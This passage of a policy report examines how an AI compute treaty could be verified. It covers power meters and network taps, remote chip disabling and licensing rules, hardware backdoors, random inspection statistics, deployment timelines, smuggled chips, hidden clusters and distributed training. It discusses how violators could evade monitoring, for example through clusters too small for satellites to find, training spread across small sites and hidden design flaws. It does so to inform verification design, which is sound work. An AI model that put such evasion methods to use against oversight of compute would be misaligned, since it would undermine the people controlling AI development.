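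The host also has to worry about what a properly working device reports. Harack and colleagues warn that someone who measured a chip's power use 1,000 times a second could extract data from it, even if the chip used confidential computing. Averaged readings would not pose the same risk, and would still let inspectors estimate the total amount of computing. A treaty could therefore limit how often and how precisely a meter reported, and the host could check the readings before they left the building.

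### Who could switch the chips off

The host would have more to fear if the device could disable chips as well as report on them. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative because it would concentrate power over other countries' data centres in the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. Governments could also abuse this power at home, for example to suppress academic research, and large AI firms could press for rules that keep out competitors.

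Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards. Governments would put these controls only on specialised AI chips, never on phones or personal computers. Chips would always be able to do some basic work, such as running any computation in a small, isolated cluster or any model that the authorities had once approved as safe. Where chips needed a licence to operate, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so no single state could shut down anyone's chips.

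This last guardrail has a cost. If the United States and China could both issue licences, each could keep its own chips running after breaking the treaty. Different approval rules would change who could stop the chips. With five states issuing licences, the possibilities include:

| Licences a chip needs | Refusals needed to stop it | If one of the five breaks the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | All five | It can keep its own chips running |
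| Three of five | Any three | Three of the others can stop its chips |
| All five | Any one | Any other state can stop its chips, but could also do so without good reason |

Under the one-licence rule, the licences could not be used to enforce the treaty against any of the five, so the five would be safe from each other. Countries outside the five would have less protection, since the five could agree to shut them down. The three-licence rule would make such enforcement possible, but a state with few allies among the five might refuse to join.

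In response to the general worry about abuse, Aarne and Petrie argue that governments would adopt these controls only if they thought AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then want some form of oversight anyway. Their devices might make that oversight more private and give more countries a say in it. This is a reasonable argument for including guardrails, but a device that can only report would avoid the problem, as long as its maker could prove that it had no hidden way to do more.

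### Designs that both sides could check

**Open designs** would let both governments, and anyone else, look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to be inadequate for a treaty, partly because chip makers rush out new products whose security customers are poorly equipped to judge. They suggest building on open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for the components that check whether a computer's software is genuine.

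A published design can still contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that many cryptographers suspect the National Security Agency of weakening. Two cryptographers showed in 2007 how such a backdoor could work, but the US standards agency did not withdraw the method until 2014. Aarne and Petrie therefore want engineers from both sides to justify every design choice to each other, so that anyone trying to add a subtle weakness would have to give a good reason for the choice that creates it. This joint scrutiny matters most for the sealed enclosure, because mathematical methods that can check a processor's logic are much less useful for physical defences.

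Simple devices would help both sides confirm that a manufacturer had followed the design. According to Harack and colleagues, engineers can reliably image chips with a single layer and components much larger than those in the latest AI chips. Network taps and power meters could use such chips. But simple chips are slower, and Harack and colleagues do not know whether hardware that both sides could trust would keep up with the traffic in a large data centre.

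Letting each side make its own device would reduce the need to trust the other's. Harack and colleagues ask whether two independently designed recorders could monitor the same traffic and produce the same hashes. If the hashes differed, both sides would know something was wrong, and a third recorder from another country could help show which recorder was at fault.

Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement for FlexHEGs, in which everything would pass through two security processors, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures put the security equipment at about 5 per cent of the chip's cost, which the second processor might raise to about 10 per cent. If the processors' outputs did not match, the device might lock, which would let either bloc stop the chips by secretly making its own processor give a wrong answer. An alarm that called in inspectors instead would not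 give either bloc that power, but it would give a cheat more time.

They also suggest that each bloc could make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips. The maker would want these to be hard to open, since it would rely on them to detect cheating. This would work less well for the processor inside, because the maker could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

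### Opening devices at random

The two sides could agree on a good design and still receive bad copies. To guard against this, inspectors could pick some finished devices at random, take them apart and compare them with the design. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the devices and the inspectors examine 300, the chance of finding at least one altered device is about 95 per cent, by the same sampling formula as for declared work. The method is much weaker against a smaller number of alterations. For a stock of 100,000 devices, the chances are:

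| Altered devices | Share of the stock | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.3% |

Aarne and Petrie would test about one device in every 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. (A footnote in their report mislabels the formula as the chance of including none.) The remaining 37 per cent chance of missing them all is high, because if each device monitored one H100, 1,000 altered devices would be enough to hide a banned run that took about a month. Testing about three devices in every 1,000 would raise the chance of including at least one to 95 per cent.

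These figures also assume that inspectors recognise an altered device when they open it. If they did so only half the time, examining 300 devices when 1 per cent were altered would give a 78 per cent chance of identifying at least one. Inspectors would also have to take samples from working data centres, because the first examination could not detect changes the host later made to the other devices.

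Random inspection would not catch a flaw in the approved design, because all 300 devices would match the design and pass. Examining all 100,000 would not help either. Only people who study the design or attack the device are likely to find such a flaw, so random inspection can supplement open review but not replace it.

Aarne and Petrie would also make it hard to send altered devices to a chosen place. Factories would send devices to randomly selected testing sites, and customers would receive a random assortment of them. Representatives of each major bloc would watch production, and intelligence agencies could earn rewards for showing that they could corrupt it. An attacker would have to defeat several of these measures at once.

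Destroying samples is more practical for off-chip devices than for AI chips. At 2025 prices, 300 H100s cost about $9 million, and the latest chips are the hardest to image. Inspectors could afford larger samples of a power meter or network tap made from older chips, and they would have a better chance of understanding what they saw.

### Tests that would settle the question

Most of the case for trusting these devices still rests on designs and arguments. When Ansari reviewed the main on-chip proposals in April 2026, nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or Petrie's embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attack. The team attacking Lucid Computing's equipment could provide some of the first public results for off-chip devices. The tests would have to cover both tampering and backdoors to persuade two rival governments.

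To test whether inspectors could detect tampering, specialists with the resources of a state could alter some devices in a large finished batch, and inspectors who did not know which ones had been altered would try to pick them out. If the inspectors found all of 60 altered devices, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that inspectors would detect at least 95 per cent of similar attacks. The inspectors would also have to recognise unaltered devices. If they wrongly suspected 1 per cent of these, a site with 10,000 devices would face 100 false accusations at each inspection.

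Each side could hide flaws in copies of the design to test how well the other's engineers find backdoors. If the engineers missed many of them, their failure to find a flaw in the real design would be weak evidence that it had none. To test whether the device could be used for spying, the host could put a long random number in the memory of a test cluster and challenge the inspecting side to extract it through the device. A single success would show that this version was unsafe to install.

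Recorders made by the two sides would need a long trial on ordinary traffic. If their records often differed when nobody was cheating, inspectors would have to investigate frequent false alarms or ignore small differences, which a cheat could exploit.

An attack that worked on every copy and left no trace would be enough to reject a design. Passing the tests would be less conclusive, since the other side's best specialists might have kept an attack secret. The strongest evidence for a design would be that both governments installed it in data centres that did valuable work, after their own intelligence agencies had tried to break the final version. If off-chip devices passed these tests and on-chip mechanisms did not, the parties could still monitor traffic and power without either side having to trust the inside of the other's chips.

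## Whether the hardware could be ready in time and cover enough chips

Verification hardware that both sides trusted would still fail if it came too late or covered too few chips. Off-chip devices could plausibly be ready by about 2030, but features built into new chips might not be widespread until the early or mid-2030s. Coverage is the harder problem, because the devices check only the chips that a party has declared, and a hidden cluster too small for satellites to find reliably could still break the strictest proposed limits.

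### How long the devices would take

Nobody has completed a project of this kind, so all the estimates are informed guesses. The last column of the table assumes that serious work starts in January 2027.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time needed | Ready by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cankaya and colleagues, June 2026 | One demonstration network tap | A few months | 2027 |
| Scher, November 2024 | A secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | 2028 to 2030 |
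| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | A whole scheme for checking data centres | "A few years", with serious efforts | No date |
| Scher, November 2024 | New chips with stronger security, including time to spread | 2 to 5 years | 2029 to 2032 |
| Onni Aarne and others, 2024, cited by Ansari | Metering built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Mid-2032 to 2035 |

The two estimates for new chips seem to differ mainly in how quickly the chips would replace old ones. If chips last four years and factories make the same number each year, a new design spreads to a quarter of the stock each year and reaches all of it in four. It spreads faster in a growing market. If the stock doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, seven-eighths of all chips would have it after three years. But a treaty might cap chip production, which would slow the replacement of older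 chips. Millions of chips would also still lack the feature, and their number matters more than their share because about 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

Retrofitted devices avoid this wait, but many would have to be made and installed. With one network tap for each pod of 72 chips, the world's 20.2 million AI chips would need about 280,000 taps. Installing them all within a year would mean fitting about 770 a day. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest versions of off-chip devices would require redesigned equipment around the chips, so these would also have to wait for new hardware.

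The taps are also only one part of a system. Baker and colleagues list two other missing parts: software that can confirm from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, and small clusters that both sides can secure. If each of the three parts had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready within three years, the chance of all three being ready would be about 51 per cent. An estimate for one device is therefore likely to be too optimistic for the whole system. The estimate by Harack and colleagues covers a whole scheme, but the serious efforts it assumes had barely begun by August 2026, when IFP counted about 50 people working on technical AI verification.

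### What could change in the meantime

AI is advancing quickly enough that a delay of a few years matters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses three growth rates for the present, unregulated industry. Spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, the computation a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold, and better algorithms make each operation about three times as useful each year. Together, these increase the effective computation behind the largest models about 14-fold a year, which would be about 3,000-fold over three years if the trends held.

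Rahman assumes that under a treaty like the MIRI draft, software would improve by 50 per cent a year and hardware by 6 per cent, while spending would grow by 3 per cent. Combined growth would be about 1.6-fold a year, or 4.4-fold over three years. These rates come from correspondence with Scher and colleagues, not from measurement, and they would be too low if the treaty's limits on research failed. Even so, the slower growth expected under a treaty is a strong reason to sign one before the devices are ready. A treaty that relied on inspectors at first would give engineers time to finish the hardware while AI development was slower.

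One possible deadline is when AI systems can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for this range from 2028 to 2033. Retrofitted devices could be ready near the start of that period, while features in new chips might not be ready until near its end or later. In July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers were already asking for tools to pace automated research, so it is safer to plan for the early forecasts.

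Ansari adds a second deadline, because a treaty can control chip manufacturing only while it stays concentrated enough, and on-chip metering could take about that long to develop and spread. Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about the near future, because they think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years and that a secret factory could not now make frontier AI chips. Both views can be right if manufacturing stays concentrated for three or four more years. That would be long enough to retrofit devices and start tracking new chips, but perhaps too short for a feature that becomes widespread only in 2032 or later.

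### Chips that nobody has declared

The value of any device depends on how many chips the parties declare and on whether the other side can check the number. Outsiders know much more about who owns the world's AI chips than about where the chips are:

| What outsiders know | Number of chips | Share of 20.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| The facility that houses them | About 3 million | 15% |
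| Their location, through Nvidia's tracking software | More than 100,000 | About 0.5% |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's research, as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten. The facility count is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to their owners, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but there may be no such cluster, since the chips may belong to many small owners.

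Smuggling can make chips hard to track. Epoch AI added up public allegations of chips diverted or missing by the end of 2025, and the total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing capacity that China is thought to have made or imported legally. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total smuggled into China is higher, because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

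The Chinese government could find smuggled chips and declare them under a treaty, but the United States would have no reliable count to compare with the declaration. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered and tries to estimate the total indirectly, from chip supplies and from the needs of Chinese AI models.

Chip tracking had begun on a small scale by late 2026 to enforce US export controls. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. On 30 November Nvidia said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. But Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not said when the rule would start,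 which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. Earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software was still voluntary for customers outside one partner programme, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from all users.

The US Congress may require more. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December it was still a bill, though some lawmakers wanted to attach proposals on chip exports to the annual defence bill, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. These measures show that a chip maker can introduce location software quickly under pressure from its government. But a treaty registry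 would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips from Huawei, Google and other makers.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests that data centres could file confidential lists of their hardware, much as nuclear facilities must already file itemised lists of their nuclear material with inspectors. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the authority to demand the lists. A treaty could create that authority, so this obstacle applies more to a registry kept before a treaty than to one kept under it.

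### What a hidden cluster could do

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and detection quickly becomes less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

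The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding every data centre in a country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying its public mapping can miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

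A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Whether such a cluster is a serious threat depends on the limit the treaty sets.

The last column of the next table assumes that outsiders need a year to find a hidden site. One H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so dividing the limit by this number gives the size of the largest cluster that could not exceed the limit before being found.

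| Proposal | Ban on training above | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s | Time for 100,000 | Largest cluster that cannot break the ban in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | About 80 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | About 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | About 80,000 |

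Satellites that reliably found sites with 10,000 H100s would be enough to protect a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not the two lower limits. If a state could hide 100,000 H100s for a year, even the 10²⁷ limit would not be quite safe.

This is not a good argument for choosing the highest limit. Rahman cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a ban above 10²⁷ would still allow runs up to about 15 times as large. If models of that size are dangerous, the treaty would be easy to verify but would not prevent the danger.

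Three of the proposals would also regulate computing clusters above a threshold size or speed. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues set it at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre sets it at 10¹⁸, about 1,000. All three rules would cover clusters much smaller than satellites can reliably find, so compliance would depend mostly on records of who bought the chips and on people willing to report violations.

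### How a violator's needs shrink over time

**Better algorithms** reduce the number of chips that a given model requires. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year, so a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 after about 2.1 years, and satellites could then miss a site large enough to develop it. If a treaty's limits on research slowed software progress to Rahman's 50 per cent a year, the same reduction would take about 5.7 years. In this example, the limits would keep satellites useful for an extra three and a half years.

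**Training spread over distant sites** is becoming easier as new methods work over slower connections, and it makes the size of any single site less informative. Rahman modelled a well-funded developer that used only clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. In the model, this developer could exceed every published training threshold, including the one in the MIRI draft. Rahman works at MIRI and is criticising a colleague's proposal, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as partisan.

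In Rahman's results, the hardware for spreading a run of 10²⁶ FLOP across small sites costs more than 100 times as much as the hardware for a run of 10²⁵. The larger run also produces a model only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre, because small sites have too little memory for the best design. Spreading out the work is therefore a much bigger threat to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP than to one of 10²⁶ or more.

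There is less evidence at large scales. The largest published run that used these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number, and assumes that the violator has enough good training data. Rahman considers the main finding robust but says the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are substantially uncertain.

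**Computation after training** can also make a model more capable. Developers can train a finished model further on particular tasks, or let it use more computation on each answer. Rahman cites research suggesting that extra computation on each answer can substitute for some of the computation in training. A model that kept to a training limit could then perform like one that had exceeded it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that many small sites running a model could together match one large deployment, while each was too small to notice.

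The MIRI draft partly addresses this by limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. But that is a tenth of the limit for new models, so a hidden cluster of any size could reach it in a tenth of the time. The draft has no similar limit on how much computation developers may use to run existing models.

### Replies and their costs

The main reply is to count chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher recommended this in 2024, arguing that small sites would come to matter more and that a state that already had the chips could probably hide a site with a few thousand of them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty body tracked every new chip from the factory, investigators would need to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. Tracking also works against distributed training, because spreading training across sites takes more chips in total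 than training at one site.

The weakness of tracking is the stock of chips that factories have already shipped, which would shrink slowly. If 5 per cent of the chips in a hidden stock failed each year, 77 per cent would still work after five years. Every year without a registry also adds to the number that investigators would later have to find. Scher had urged governments to track the resale of H100s closely throughout 2025, but the allegations that Epoch AI collected suggest that many chips went missing.

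Rahman would extend registration to cover a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which would make distributed training more expensive. This would also require more universities and small companies to register their equipment. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to be ineffective, and thinks technical measures need to be supplemented by whistleblowers, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

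Limits on research would slow the improvement of algorithms, but they would also delay useful work and, less obviously, make longer secret training runs worthwhile. A training run is worth continuing only until someone could overtake it by starting later with better methods and equipment. Rahman estimates this period at about four and a half months at present rates of progress, and about two years under a treaty that slowed progress. A violator could therefore make good use of a small cluster for much longer, although a two-year project would give employees and intelligence agencies more time to expose it.

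The treaty body could instead lower its thresholds as algorithms improved. To offset software progress of 50 per cent a year, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²³ after five years. Domestic regulators face pressure to raise theirs. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the computation used to train leading models keeps growing. A treaty that lowered its limit would restrict more companies each year, including some whose work was legal when they began.

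Lower thresholds would also bring many more sites under monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these have no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which do. Scher warns that monitoring gaming processors as well could seriously affect privacy.

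Inspectors alone could not cover 10,000 data centres for long. Two resident inspectors at each would mean 20,000 people, most of them watching small clusters that posed little risk. Devices that reported automatically could cover small declared sites much more cheaply, so lower thresholds strengthen the case for verification hardware. Lower thresholds also make undeclared sites harder to find, and better devices on declared chips would not help with that.
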